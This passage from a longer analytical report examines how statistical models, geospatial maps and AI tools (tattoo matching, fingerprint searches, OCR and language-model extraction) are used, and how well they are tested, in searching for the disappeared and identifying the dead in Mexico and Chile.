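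A naive model would count every municipality without a report as empty. HRDAG and its partners avoided this by leaving such places unlabelled and choosing 100 quiet municipalities as their examples of empty ones. Suppose that 20 of those 100 are on main roads and 80 are remote. A model that looked only at remoteness would then give these scores:

| Violent municipalities | With graves | With reported graves | Naive score | Score using the 100 quiet municipalities |
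|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on main roads | 40 | 30 | 30% | 30/(30 + 20) = 60% |
| 100 remote | 60 | 6 | 6% | 6/(6 + 80) = 7% |

Both methods rank the municipalities the wrong way round. Testing the model on reported graves would not reveal the mistake. If the model flagged only municipalities on main roads, it would identify 30 of the 36 with reported graves, or 83%, but only 40 of the 100 that have graves.

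The other variables can correct this. If all 200 violent municipalities have high murder rates and the 100 quiet ones have low rates, a single murder-rate threshold separates the two groups completely. The remote municipalities then score as high as the other violent ones, and the model makes no errors on its test. But it does little more than list violent places, and cannot rank one above another. The correction also fails where people are as afraid to report a murder as they are to report a grave.

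Data Cívica's *Comunicado Plataforma Fosas* provides good evidence that Mexican records have gaps of this kind. It compares the sources for 2006 to June 2023. State prosecutors recorded the most graves in Sonora (750), Veracruz (548) and Tamaulipas (475). In press reports and other open sources, Guerrero came first (388), followed by Veracruz (361) and Sonora (221). A model trained on prosecutors' records would be skewed towards Sonora, and one trained on press reports towards Guerrero.

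The records also depend on who dares to search. In Jalisco, relatives find most of the graves, according to *Huellas en la tierra* (Cartagena López and Pérez González, 2025). *Geographies of cruelty* (García Cruz and Juárez Martín, 2026) also attributes changes in where graves are found across the country to families' searches as well as to violence.

The model's developers know about this problem and assume from the start that many graves appear in no source. In an interview quoted by Boing Boing, Patrick Ball said that some places produce no reports because "the people who do the reporting risk getting killed." For this reason, the team did not treat a lack of reports as a lack of graves, and it added prosecutors' records to the press reports. If a municipality scores high in the version of the model that uses official records and low in the version without them, journalists may be unable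 to work there.

Meltis and colleagues recommend paying most attention to municipalities that score high in both versions. That is sensible, but agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same variables, the same 100 quiet municipalities and the same press reports. Neither includes unreported graves. The second opinion at Patio 29 had a similar weakness.

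HRDAG says the predictions help advocates draw public attention and government resources to likely places, and give families arguments to use with officials. The bias does less harm when the model is used this way, because a high score gives relatives in a neglected municipality one more reason to demand a search. A low score doesn't justify refusing a search, since it may reflect past neglect, which a refusal would continue.

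Statisticians can also estimate how many graves are missing from every list. If the press reports *a* graves, prosecutors record *b*, and *m* graves appear on both lists, the simplest estimate of the total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

Multiple systems estimation uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many graves are missing from all of them. Suppose the press has reported 200 graves, official records contain 300, and 100 are in both. The two lists contain 400 different graves, but the estimated total is 600, so 200 would be on neither list. HRDAG and others have used the method to estimate numbers of victims in Guatemala, Peru and elsewhere. With only two lists, it assumes that a grave's presence on one does not affect its chance of being on the other. If journalists and prosecutors avoid the same dangerous places, the estimate will be too low, so Ruiz Reyes and colleagues recommend at least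 three lists. They also point out that nobody has used the method to decide where to search.

### Narrowing the search in Baja California

Even a correct prediction for a municipality gives searchers little help in deciding where to dig. Baja California, in the far north-west, covers 71,450 square kilometres and has seven municipalities, which average more than 10,000 square kilometres each. At the pace of EAAF's first season at La Perla, digging trenches across an area that size would take about 250,000 seasons. Meltis and colleagues acknowledged the problem and asked families, journalists and forensic teams for more precise information about where graves had been found.

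Data Cívica and the university then worked on Baja California with Elementa DDHH, a human rights organization, and CentroGeo, a geographic research centre. *Finding Clandestine Graves*, published by Citizen Evidence Lab in June 2022, describes their method. The researchers used freedom of information requests to obtain records of 144 graves found between 2009 and 2021. Only 52 records included coordinates, so they worked with those.

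They began by testing whether the graves were clustered. If *n* points are scattered at random over an area *A*, the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour is about

½ × √(*A*/*n*)

For 52 graves in the whole state, this gives 18.5 km. The researchers calculated 16 km, perhaps because they drew the area's boundary differently. The actual average was 7 km, so the graves were much closer together than chance would explain.

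The researchers concluded that perpetrators do not choose sites at random. That is surely true, but the test is weak evidence for it. About 94% of the state's people live in towns and cities, so petrol stations would probably be clustered too. The test also includes only graves that the authorities found, and the researchers warn that these may be mostly near cities.

Next they used Ripley's K function, which counts how many other graves lie within a given distance of each known one and compares the count with what a random scatter would produce. They inferred that new graves were likely to lie between 18 and 28 km from a known grave. There seems to be little reason for a searcher to skip the first 18 km, because the K function counts everything up to a given distance. A strong result at 18 to 28 km therefore describes the size of a cluster and does not imply that its middle is empty. The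 nearest known grave was on average only 7 km away. The ring between 18 and 28 km around each grave is also very large, at π × (28² − 18²), or about 1,450 square kilometres.

**Access and privacy.** The most useful part of the work assumes that a killer needs a place he can reach quickly and where nobody will see him. The researchers divided the state into cells and calculated the travel time to each one from the nearest urban area, using speed limits, slopes and vegetation. They then placed random viewpoints along the roads and calculated how often each cell was visible from them. They called the cells that were easy to reach and hard to see "clandestine space". These cells covered 32% of the state and contained 41 of the 52 graves.

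If graves were spread evenly, 32% of the state would contain about 17 graves. By the measure used earlier for DNA and sensors, being in clandestine space multiplies the odds that a site holds a grave by about 0.79/0.32, or 2.5. As with Santillán's map of Guatemalan graves, some of this effect may only reflect where people have searched. Adding the rings reduced the search area by another 10%.

A human body contains about 2.6 kg of nitrogen, which fertilises the plants above a grave and makes their leaves greener. The researchers looked for this effect in satellite images from 2016 to 2020. Each pixel was 10 metres wide, so they expected to detect only burials of several dozen bodies. They tried the method on a grave in Tijuana where a dozen bodies had been found, and the nearest patch of unusual growth was about 25 metres away. They suggest that the image may have been slightly out of line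 with the map, but do not claim that the grave caused the patch. Farm fertiliser and running water can also make plants greener.

In 2023 the team repeated the analysis with 160 graves, according to Citizen Evidence Lab's *On the Path to Proving Our Model*. Clandestine space now covered 17.2% of the state and contained 144 of the graves, or 90%. Graves were therefore 5.2 times as dense there as in the state as a whole (0.90/0.172), roughly double the earlier figure. Combining clandestine space with the search distances ruled out more than 80% of the territory.

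These figures measure how well the map fits graves the team already had. The update included 108 graves that were not in the original analysis. A fair test would have been to keep the 2022 map unchanged and count how many of the 108 fell inside it. Instead, the researchers reported a result for a revised map and all 160 graves together, and they say the reduction of more than 80% involved adjusting the model's parameters.

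They also stopped using a single ring for the whole state, because in other states they had found no clear distance at which graves cluster. Instead, they divided the Baja California graves into four local groups and calculated a distance for each. These distances ranged from 21 to 43 km, which suggests that the original 18 to 28 km was not a general rule about how killers behave.

Even the smaller clandestine space covers about 12,300 square kilometres, an area larger than Lebanon. The researchers stress that they cannot pinpoint a location or tell a search party which way to go.

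### What the families found

Three groups of relatives organized a search brigade in Baja California in April 2023. More than 100 people took part over 15 days, visiting all seven municipalities. These brigades normally rely on information that families collect themselves, such as testimony. This time the researchers also gave the brigade maps with polygons marking the areas likely to contain graves.

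Citizen Evidence Lab reports that the families' brigade used the model's maps to make "two positive findings of clandestine graves". The account does not include how many bodies the graves held or whether anyone has identified them.

The maps' contribution is harder to judge, because the brigade may have had testimony pointing to the same places. Measuring it would require a record of how many places the searchers checked inside and outside the polygons, and what they found in each. If they had checked 100 places inside and 100 outside, both graves would be inside by chance about one time in four, even if the maps were useless. Two finds are encouraging, but a few more brigades would have to keep such records before anyone could say that the maps save time.

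*Where are they?* cites the same two graves as its example of a successful predictive map in Mexico. Its first author, Jorge Ruiz Reyes, helped build both the municipal model and the Baja California maps. The review says that the municipal predictions have been used for advocacy, not for field searches. It calls the Baja California work effective but also says that most methods of this kind "have yet to be comprehensively validated in the field", which seems the better summary of the evidence.

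Elsewhere, the review found many models but few tests of their predictions. To map likely grave sites in Colombia's Casanare region, the forensic organization EQUITAS adapted a program that ecologists use to predict where a species lives. The review cites this case as an example of how universities and private organizations often lack the authority to test their predictions. An Italian team tested its map only on simulated graves.

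The clearest confirmation came from Ethiopia, where satellite images showed new mass graves in two villages in the Tigray region in October 2022 and an inspection on the ground verified them. But as at Srebrenica, analysts were looking for freshly dug graves after a massacre, rather than predicting where graves from earlier years might lie.

In Argentina, EAAF and physicists modelled people instead of terrain. They drew a network of the disappeared in Tucumán and looked for clusters. If several members of a cluster had passed through one detention centre, the others might have too. This is a mathematical version of the reasoning EAAF already used to connect groups of prisoners with groups of bodies. The method requires detailed knowledge of who knew whom, which is often missing when a criminal gang abducts a stranger.

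Ruiz Reyes and colleagues conclude that models should complement the experience of relatives and forensic teams, never replace it. They also warn that an untested method can raise families' hopes without reason. A group that spends two weeks searching the desert because of a misleading red patch on a map loses time and money, and may trust the next map less.

### What holds the searches back

Better records would improve the predictions more than a better algorithm would. Of the 144 graves in the first Baja California dataset, 92 had no coordinates, although someone had visited each of those places and a phone can record a position in seconds. The obstacle was not technical where officials knew the location but failed to record or release it.

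Investigations are also scarce. *¿Y las investigaciones?* (Morales, 2026) reports 3,869 investigation files for more than 120,000 missing people, or about 3%. In *Desapariciones se 'disparan'; 72 mil cuerpos sin identificar* (Castillo, 2026), Juan Pablo Albán Alencastro, chair of the UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances, says that impunity exceeds 98% and cites attacks on mothers who search for their children. An arrested gunman or driver might lead investigators to a particular field, which no map of Baja California has done, but prosecutors have little chance of getting such information when so few cases are investigated.

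Some remains are in fragments, and Data Cívica found that open sources had counted 44,935 more of these than state prosecutors had. As in Bosnia, fragments take far more DNA testing than whole skeletons, and in Mexico even intact bodies often remain unidentified.

Graves that have been found may not enter the official record. In October 2026, search groups in Sonora planned to ask federal prosecutors to recognise 204 graves located in the state in 2025, according to El Imparcial's *Buscadoras pedirán a la FGR reconocer 204 fosas localizadas en Sonora* (2026). That is about six times the federal prosecutors' figure for the whole country that year. The groups also want a specialised prosecutor's office and a forensic centre.

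## Mexico: matching tattoos, fingerprints and faces of the unidentified dead

In October 2025 Mexico had more than 72,000 unidentified bodies, over half the number of missing people. Holz, Carrillo-Nuñez and colleagues (2025), in *La identificación de personas fallecidas en México*, consider it very likely that some of the missing are among the unidentified dead, so some relatives digging in the hills and deserts may be looking for people who are already in a mortuary or a public cemetery.

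Nobody knows how many of the unidentified dead are people who have been reported missing. Mexico News Daily's *Half of Jalisco's missing persons remain unidentified in morgues* compares 6,249 unidentified bodies in Jalisco, a western state, in 2021 with 12,819 people reported missing there. The headline is correct only if the bodies belong to those people, but some may belong to people from other states or people nobody reported missing.

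### Full mortuaries and separate databases

Mexico's forensic services took in 97,920 bodies in 2025, according to Vanguardia's *México recibió casi 98 mil cadáveres en 2025* (2026). Relatives could presumably identify most of them quickly, but if even 5% had no such relatives, the services would have about 4,900 more unidentified bodies from that year alone.

Novedades de Tabasco's *Saturación forense* (2026), citing the national statistics institute, puts the number of bodies held in mortuaries at almost 11,000. Even if all of them were unidentified, they would make up about 15% of the 72,000. Many of the others are probably in common graves, since *Los que no pueden ser honrados* (Méndez, 2026) reports that a large share of unidentified bodies end up there. If staff buried a body without taking fingerprints, photographs or a DNA sample, no database can help identify it until someone exhumes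 it.

In 2018 people in Guadalajara, Jalisco's capital, complained about the smell from a refrigerated trailer that kept turning up in different parts of the city. It held 273 unidentified bodies, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). Overcrowding continues elsewhere. In October 2026 families in Sinaloa unofficially estimated that more than 400 unidentified bodies had accumulated in the centre of the state, some stacked on top of each other, according to unomásuno's *Denuncian que hay más de 400 cuerpos sin identificar, en Sinaloa*. Micaela González, one of the searchers, wants the state to identify missing people separately from its daily work on newly arrived bodies.

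The information is scattered too. Different institutions run the forensic services in different states, according to INEGI's *Servicios periciales y/o servicio médico forense 2025* (2025). The law provides for links between the national registers of missing people and of the unidentified dead and a national bank of forensic data. Sociedad Noticias' *México tiene datos para identificar cuerpos, pero no siempre los cruza* (2026) argues that much of the necessary information exists but that officials do not always compare it. In March 2026 the federal government sorted the records of 130,178 missing people as follows:

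| State of the record | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 46,742 | 36% |
| Enough data, and signs of activity after the disappearance | 40,308 | 31% |
| Complete, but no match found | 43,128 | 33% |

Some people in the second row may be alive, or someone else may have used their identity. Software can do little for people in the first row until somebody fills in the missing information, usually by talking to the family.

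Mexico is also adopting CODIS, the FBI's program for comparing DNA profiles across laboratories. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico adopts FBI’s CODIS system to help identify remains of the disappeared* reports that 15 states will use it first. The State of Mexico and Tamaulipas, which have many missing people, must wait until their laboratories meet international standards. The delay is at least partly for a technical reason, since unreliable profiles could produce wrong matches.

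### Searching by tattoo

A tattoo may still be legible on a body whose face is no longer recognizable. García, Lozano and colleagues (2020) found that in Zacatecas, in north-central Mexico, tattoos and other distinguishing marks led to more recognitions of unidentified bodies than any other method, including fingerprints and DNA.

Families and specialists have usually had to look through photographs of the dead to find a tattoo. Jalisco's forensic institute still organizes sessions for this, and in November 2025 it brought photographs to two towns in Zacatecas, according to Jalisco TV.

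The Public Policy Collaborative Solutions Laboratory (Lab-Co), a non-governmental organization in Mexico, developed IdentIA to make this search faster. Frontier Tech Hub, a British government program that supports the pilot, outlines the method:

1. Forensic staff supply a photograph of the tattoo, which may come from an existing archive.
2. An AI model converts the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. Developers typically train such models on pictures with captions, so that a photograph of a rose and the words "rose tattoo" get similar numbers.
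3. A forensic expert types a description or uploads a picture of the missing person's tattoo, and the model converts that into numbers too.
4. The program lists the most similar records in its database.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom line corrects for the lists' lengths as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "rose tattoo" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a photograph of a rose (0.6, 0.8) and a photograph of a skull (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the bottom line equals 1. The rose scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the skull −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the rose ranks first.

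A list sorted this way always has something at the top, even if the missing person's body is not in the database. At Patio 29, examiners gave skeletons the wrong names partly because they mistook a good fit for an identification. Many tattoo designs are also popular. If one body in 200 had a Virgin of Guadalupe on the right arm, a collection of 6,000 bodies would include about 30 with that tattoo. A child's name with a date of birth would narrow the search much further. In either case, the forensic service still needs independent evidence to confirm the match.

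Esquivel, in *Rebuilding faces and identifying tattoos, AI joins the search for the missing*, reported in 2026 that Jalisco had just added IdentIA to its missing persons databases and that forensic services in Quintana Roo and Zacatecas were installing it. IdentIA should help most where there are the most photographs. Zacatecas had only 232 bodies in its mortuaries at the end of 2025, according to GlobalMedia's *Zacatecas ocupa el noveno lugar nacional en cadáveres sin identificar*, so specialists there could look through the photographs in much less time than those in Jalisco.

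Frontier Tech Hub has not published results from the pilot, so it is unclear how many bodies IdentIA has processed, how many families have had a relative identified because of it, or how often it misses the right body. Ángel Serrano, Lab-Co's technology coordinator, told Esquivel that the quality of the tattoo and the camera angle do not matter. That would be surprising, since skin discolours and decays after death, and the claim needs testing.

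Lab-Co could test IdentIA on bodies with a confirmed identity, as with software for matching skeletons, using descriptions the families gave before the identification. If IdentIA put the right body among its first 20 results in 90 of 100 cases, its success rate would be 90%, give or take about six percentage points.

Developers can easily overlook a whole type of case that their model misses. Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) gives an example from a different task, using AI to search about 4,000 hours of police body-camera footage from a raid in Rio de Janeiro. The first model looked for covered lenses, so it missed a camera that an officer had taken off and left recording an unchanging scene for over an hour. The researchers had to train a second model to find such cases. A tattoo-matching program might also miss a whole type of case, such as faded tattoos.

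The search also depends on what families are asked, so more interviews might help as much as a better matching model. A mother may not know about her son's tattoo or may be reluctant to mention it. INAH, Mexico's anthropology and history institute, has published advice that search offices should ask about tattoos and record them better, and that relatives should set aside stereotypes about tattooed people. Jalisco TV reports that the state's forensic institute held 703 interviews with families in 2025 to record such details and collected 1,796 DNA samples.

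Lab-Co has also built ContextIA, which extracts details such as phone numbers, licence plates and coordinates from investigation files. It answers questions with quotations and page references, so an investigator can check the answers against the file. This check does not reveal relevant pages that the program missed.

### Fingerprints and the electoral register

Fingerprint comparison has much better documented results. Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) takes fingerprints from adults who apply for a voter card, and its register has about 100 million people. INE has used the register to help identify the dead since 2016, according to its *Informe de los resultados y el estado que guarda la firma* (2024). A forensic service sends INE an unidentified person's fingerprints, and INE's software searches the register for similar prints. Fingerprint experts at the requesting institution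 then compare the prints. Under the procedure agreed with Mexico City's forensic institute, INE releases the person's details only after the experts confirm the match.

The totals below come from INE, Guerra Castillo's *Con punto de acuerdo, para exhortar a las entidades federativas a suscribir* (2025), and Andrade Morales's *Identificación de personas desaparecidas* (2026).

| Up to | Requests | Requests with at least one candidate | Matches confirmed by experts |
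|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | 81,433 | 26,698 (33%) | 12,110 |
| 20 November 2025 | 98,703 | 34,612 (35%) | 19,869 |
| 30 June 2026 | 116,360 | 45,803 (39%) | 30,352 |

By 30 September 2026 the experts had confirmed 33,065 matches (Zepeda, 2026, *INE contribuyó a confirmar 33 mil identidades y a ubicar registros*). They had confirmed more than 13,000 of those since November 2025, a large increase for a method that relies on existing science.

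By September 2024, Sonora's experts had confirmed 528 of 534 candidate matches, while those in the State of Mexico had confirmed 146 of 988 and those in Querétaro two of 83. All three used the same INE software, so the most likely explanation is that some institutions had not checked their candidates or had not told INE the result. The gap between candidates and confirmed matches is therefore not an error rate. Judging by Sonora's figures, wrong candidates seem rare when the prints are good, but INE gives no measured rate of false matches.

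Most requests still produce no candidate. The register does not cover children or foreign migrants, and INE began taking all ten fingerprints only in July 2012. Fingers may have decayed, and a poor scan can spoil a usable print. The United Nations donated 300 scanners to forensic services. Valverde (2025), in *Fingerprint Scanners Help Mexico ID Thousands*, credits them with identifying over 6,000 people, living and dead, between December 2024 and March 2025.

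Newspapers sometimes count candidate matches as identifications. Riviera Maya News' *Mexico IDs 34,000 bodies using voter data amid disappearances* counts all 34,612 requests that had produced a candidate by November 2025, although experts had confirmed fewer than 20,000 by then. A confirmed match gives only a name. INE points out that other authorities must then find relatives and establish whether anyone had reported the person missing. INE rarely learns the outcome, so it cannot say how many missing people its register has helped to find.

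INE can also start with the missing person's name. Relatives seldom have the person's fingerprints, so INE sends the prints on file to the search commission, which can compare them with those of unidentified people in mortuaries, hospitals and shelters. By June 2026 INE had handled 482,655 such requests and confirmed 135,450 records. "Confirmed" means only that the personal details in the records agree, not that the person has been found.

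Any delay caused by missing agreements with INE is political. Guerra Castillo, an opposition member of Congress, named thirteen state search commissions and four state prosecutors' offices that had not signed their own agreements by November 2025. One of the four prosecutors' offices was in Tlaxcala, whose government signed an agreement only in July 2026, according to e-Tlaxcala's *Gobierno Estatal e INE fortalecen acciones para la búsqueda e identificación* (2026).

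It is harder to say how many identifications the missing signatures prevented. INE already had a general agreement with prosecutors and forensic services, and Tlaxcala had sent 224 requests by September 2024. Guerrero also had access but had sent only one request in eight years, although journalists had counted more clandestine graves there than in any other state. Federal agencies may have sent other fingerprints from Guerrero.

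### From a name to a family

Mexico City's prosecutors have a unit that identifies the dead and looks for their relatives. By September 2026 it had identified 1,488 people but found the families of only 495, according to Quadratín México's *Unidad de FGJCDMX ha identificado mil 488 fallecidos* (2026). Better fingerprint software would not have helped with the other two-thirds, because the unit already knew who they were. The city's register of unidentified dead includes AI tools, but the prosecutor, Bertha Alcalde, did not say how many identifications they contributed to.

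Lab-Co's third tool tries to close this gap by comparing names that officials have spelled differently across databases. Lab-Co has used it for bodies that forensic services have identified but nobody has claimed. A son may be in one state's mortuary under his own name while his parents search for him in another. Someone still has to check the date of birth or the parents' names before calling a family.

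### Repaired and aged faces

Some prosecutors' offices use a program called ImageBox to clean up photographs of dead people's faces. Andrea Horcasitas, who heads the human rights program at Universidad Iberoamericana, told Esquivel that this spares relatives the most distressing pictures. Mexico City's prosecutors have also used inpainting, in which AI fills in damaged parts of an image, and then published the resulting image in a bulletin to look for the dead person's family.

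The filled-in part is a plausible guess based on other faces. If the model gives a dead man the wrong mouth, his sister may fail to recognise him, or another family may think he is theirs. Investigators could measure how often this happens by repairing photographs of people they have already identified and asking relatives or volunteers to pick them out. The Mexican bulletins have no published error rate, so investigators should use a recognition only to decide whose fingerprints or DNA to compare.

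Regresa, a pilot project at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, predicts what a child who disappeared years ago might look like now. Its leader, the anthropologist Ana Itzel Juárez Martín, wants to train its software on Mexican faces because no existing research collection is devoted to them. This might make the predictions more realistic on average, but a picture can only prompt someone to come forward, as with the computer portraits of Argentina's stolen grandchildren.

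Other families use AI for publicity. Héctor Flores helped start a project in Jalisco that animates photographs of the missing. In one video, his son, who disappeared at 19, appears to describe what happened to him. Flores could not finish watching it the first time, but he still considers such videos a perfect tool for the search and for creating empathy.

### The consortium and the risks to families

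In October 2025 universities and other organizations formed the Consortium for the Ethical Use of AI in the Search for Disappeared Persons. The consortium, which includes Horcasitas's program, discusses which techniques to use in the search and how to use them responsibly. Horcasitas says it is still waiting to see whether the tools work and how they fit into the search institutions' daily work.

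One risk is that a criminal group could use leaked data to find a witness or a searching mother. A useful database contains photographs of the dead, relatives' DNA and details of who is looking for whom, and INE's answers to search commissions can include a home address. Amnesty International (2025) counts at least 30 relatives of missing people who have been killed since 2011, 16 of them women. Lab-Co runs IdentIA offline, on the institution's own computers. This protects the pictures from outside attackers but not from a corrupt official with a password, a serious gap in a country where officials have taken part in disappearances.

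Software can't easily prevent false hope among families, but an institution can avoid some of it by keeping candidate lists inside the forensic service and contacting the family only after independent confirmation. But relatives have good reason to want to see what officials are doing, since many have learned not to trust them. A sensible compromise would be to tell families that a search has taken place and how it works, without showing them every possible match.

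### The biometric identity law

In July 2025 Mexico created a Unique Identity Platform, which will connect government records with data from private companies. The same reform adds a photograph and fingerprints to the CURP, the code that identifies each person in Mexico's population register. According to El Cronista, the government plans to connect the platform to the forensic data bank in real time and require transport, telephone, health, parcel and financial companies to share information useful to a search. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government argues that this will let officials raise an alarm immediately and find matches faster.

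This case is strongest for finding people who are still alive. A payment or a hospital visit after a disappearance may show that the person is alive, and in the first hours it could show where to look. By the government's count, an identity database has helped it locate over five times as many people as field searches have. A biometric CURP could also cover children, whom the electoral register leaves out.

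It will help much less in identifying the 72,000 bodies, because the dead cannot enrol. Their fingerprints can match only records made while they were alive, and most of those records are already in INE's register or other archives. Finishing those comparisons does not require a new identity document.

Critics worry that the same connections would let officials follow anyone's movements, calls and money. Data Cívica warns that the reforms concentrate access to personal information. It says the challenge is political and legal as well as technical, because the state must guarantee that it uses the tools only for the search. According to El Cronista, Sheinbaum replies that giving biometric data is voluntary and that officials may ask INE only for specific data on people linked to an investigation, not for the whole register.

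The new CURP will add little to the search if few people volunteer, but the privacy objection becomes stronger if services make it compulsory in practice. The dispute is therefore mainly about who may look at the data and who checks on them. A permanent log of every query would at least let an independent auditor find out whether an official had looked up a missing person or the mother searching for him.

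## Chile's National Search Plan: reading the archives by machine

In August 2023, shortly before the fiftieth anniversary of the coup, President Gabriel Boric launched Chile's National Search Plan. The official list contains 1,469 people who disappeared during the dictatorship, and by then forensic teams had identified about 300 of them. Relatives had led the search for half a century. According to the two-year progress report by the Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos, *Plan Nacional de Búsqueda Verdad y Justicia Informe Bienal* (2025), the state had no unified search strategy until work on the plan began in November 2023.

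Seenthis' *Chile searches for those missing from Pinochet dictatorship* quotes Boric telling a conference in January 2024 that artificial intelligence "will play an important role in the search". The state would scan old judicial papers, many of them typewritten, and software would look for connections that nobody had noticed.

### Where a document can still lead

A disappearance may leave traces in several offices: an arrest in a police log, a transfer in a prison register, a relative's complaint in a court file, a body in a morgue book. The plan's researchers try to join these records into a "trajectory", the path from a person's arrest to their death and the place where their remains ended up. They can also start with unidentified bones and work backwards.

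The researchers also compare trajectories. If two prisoners from different towns, with no known connection, appear in the same guard's statements, a judge has a reason to ask the guard about both men and anyone else held there that week. But somebody has to notice the link, which is difficult if the statements are in different courts' files.

*Propuesta de objetivo para proyecto de colaboración*, a short proposal from the planning stage, explains that officials wanted software because the archives were too large for any group of people to go through by hand. The software would pick out documents that looked relevant, and an analyst would read and check them and enter the useful facts in a database.

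Even an accurate burial record may not lead to a body, because the army later emptied some of the graves. In late 1978 investigators found the bodies of fifteen men in disused lime kilns at Lonquén, outside Santiago. The army then had its units secretly dig up other victims and destroy the remains, an operation code-named Retiro de Televisores ("removal of televisions"). The units emptied the ravine near Lake Rapel, among other places, and investigators later found fragments of men from Paine there. Searchers following a correct record of a 1973 burial may therefore find only a few small bones. To trace the rest of the body, they would need a second document or a witness to the removal.

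The plan's monitoring committee, which includes relatives, academics and a priest, says searchers have found so few remains, often only small fragments that are hard to identify, because of this second disappearance. Reading the archives faster can't reverse that physical loss.

### Angelus and the first university project

Mexico's National Search Commission gave Chile's officials access to Angelus, a Mexican system for documents about victims of enforced disappearance, which they could use as an example. Staff tag the people, places and organizations in each document and the relations between them. Angelus then draws a graph with people and places as points and relations as lines.

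In February 2023 the human rights undersecretariat, part of the justice ministry, signed an agreement with the Instituto Milenio Fundamento de los Datos (IMFD), a Chilean data science institute. According to a ministry note, *Trabajo de IA sobre víctimas de desaparición forzada*, the institute's director, a postdoctoral researcher and an undergraduate intern then tried two approaches. They turned the ministry's existing human rights database into a graph like that of Angelus, and they applied language models to the data.

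Most of the links in the graph were spurious, remote or impossible to understand. The old database was badly structured, and nobody had documented what its tables meant. The institute also lacked the processors it needed for the models. The undersecretariat tried and failed to buy computing power through a state purchasing agreement, and it had no money to pay students to decipher the tables. By the last quarter of 2023 the project had produced only the graph and some experiments with language models, which the institute never formally delivered.

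The ministry doesn't blame the researchers and calls the institute a strategic ally. The obstacles were mainly money and procurement, and the same people might have got much further with a few servers and assistants. But the poor database was a technical problem that any successor would have had to deal with.

### From a scanned page to a lead

In late 2023 the ministry put the design of a new platform out to tender, and Unholster, a Chilean data company, won. CIPER, a centre for investigative journalism in Santiago, has published Unholster's draft, *Anteproyecto Plan Nacional de Búsqueda Hito 3* (2023), and the two ministry papers. Together they show how the machine reading was supposed to work.

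Unholster received a hard drive with 95,707 files, 46,992 of them PDFs. It picked 100 of the PDFs at random, which contained 9,142 pages and about 2.7 million words. If the other PDFs are similar, the full set contains about 1.27 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 1,600 hours a year would need about 53 years to read it. Unholster's software processed the sample in half an hour, so the company estimated that the full set would take ten days.

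**Scanning.** The ministry's archive staff were already scanning papers and describing them by hand in Alexandria, a library catalogue that holds descriptions but not the documents. The likely mistakes are simple ones, such as a skipped page, a faint copy or a file that nobody can trace back to its box. Later steps can't recover a page that nobody scanned. The system's design protects scanned files by giving each one a permanent identifier, preventing anyone from altering the original, and logging who did what, when and from which computer.

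**Recognising the characters.** The software draws a rectangle around each block of text and converts the image inside it into letters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). Unholster then checked every word against a dictionary and scored each block:

quality = recognised words / total words × 100

The 100 documents contained 211,804 blocks, with these scores:

| Words recognised | Blocks | Share of blocks |
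|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 43,016 | 20% |
| 40 to 80% | 22,923 | 11% |
| Over 80% | 145,865 | 69% |

This was a first test with free software. The ministry's note says the platform itself runs each section of text through several OCR models in turn, so it should do better.

The score can also mislead. It counts "ILTMA", a standard abbreviation in the title of Chilean courts, as an error because the dictionary did not contain it, and it leaves out words that the software failed to detect. In one document the software joined a case number to the receiving office's stamp, but the block still scored 85.7% because most of the words were real. Blocks also range from a smudge to a whole paragraph, so the 20% with the lowest scores probably contain less than 20% of the text.

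For a search, which words are wrong matters much more than how many. In the test, the software read the surname Farias as "Parias". A page entirely in handwriting scored 37.2%, and a typed page with handwritten notes and a signature scored 26.7%. Officers' names often appear in handwriting or signatures, so the software could read almost all of a report correctly except the name of the man who signed it. As with Guatemala's police papers, a useful test would measure accuracy on names separately.

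**Finding names, places and dates.** Another model goes through the text and labels each name as a person, place or organization. Chilean names make this difficult. Concepción is both a large city and a woman's name. For many years Santiago had an avenue called 11 de Septiembre, after the date of the coup, so a model could mistake an address for the date of an event. Aliases are harder still, because a guard whom prisoners knew only by a nickname may appear under his real name in the army's papers, and nothing in the spelling connects the two.

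**Merging variants of a name.** The software must then decide whether two names belong to the same person. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of letters that must be changed, added or removed to turn one name into the other. "Parias" is one change away from "Farias", so a program that tolerates one change will correct the misreading. But "Arias", a different and common surname, is also one change away from "Parias". A stricter limit makes the program less likely to merge two people, but more likely to split one person's records in two.

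Wrongly merging two people's records can do more damage, because it adds someone else's history to the victim's. If the program merges the records of a prisoner killed in Santiago with those of a man of nearly the same name in Temuco, investigators may look for the prisoner's grave 600 kilometres from where he died. Second surnames, birth dates and national identity numbers help to tell people apart, but old documents often omit them and some people never had an identity number.

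The platform compares each name with the victims, witnesses, agents and detention sites in the old human rights database. This works best for people investigators already know about. A witness nobody has interviewed won't be in the database, and the program might wrongly attach his statement to a known person with a similar name. When a match is uncertain, the platform can list several possible people for a name, which is safer than forcing a choice.

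**Linking people to events.** A large language model then looks for statements of the form "X suffered Z in place Y at the hands of M" and adds them to a graph. This should be a great improvement on linking everyone who appears on the same page. If a page lists *n* people, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

so a list of 100 prisoners produces 4,950 links, nearly all of them useless.

A language model can make other mistakes, such as overlooking the word "not" or recording a rumour as something the witness saw. The source itself may also be false. In 1975 the dictatorship planted reports in the foreign press claiming that 119 disappeared people had died abroad, many of them killed by their own comrades. A model that extracted those reports accurately would add false accounts of their deaths to the graph. Each link therefore has to show who made the claim and in which document, so that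 an investigator can judge whether to believe it.

**Searching.** Investigators can search the text directly, or look up a person and follow the links. These searches fail in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that OCR, labelling, merging and event extraction each handle 90% of cases correctly, and that their errors are independent. The share of facts that reach the graph intact is

0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 66%

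A plain text search depends only on the OCR, so it could still find 90%. If it also matches names that are one letter off, it will return Farias, Parias and Arias, and the investigator can check the pages and decide. The graph is useful for finding connections that nobody would think to search for, but an empty result from it is weak evidence that the archive contains nothing.

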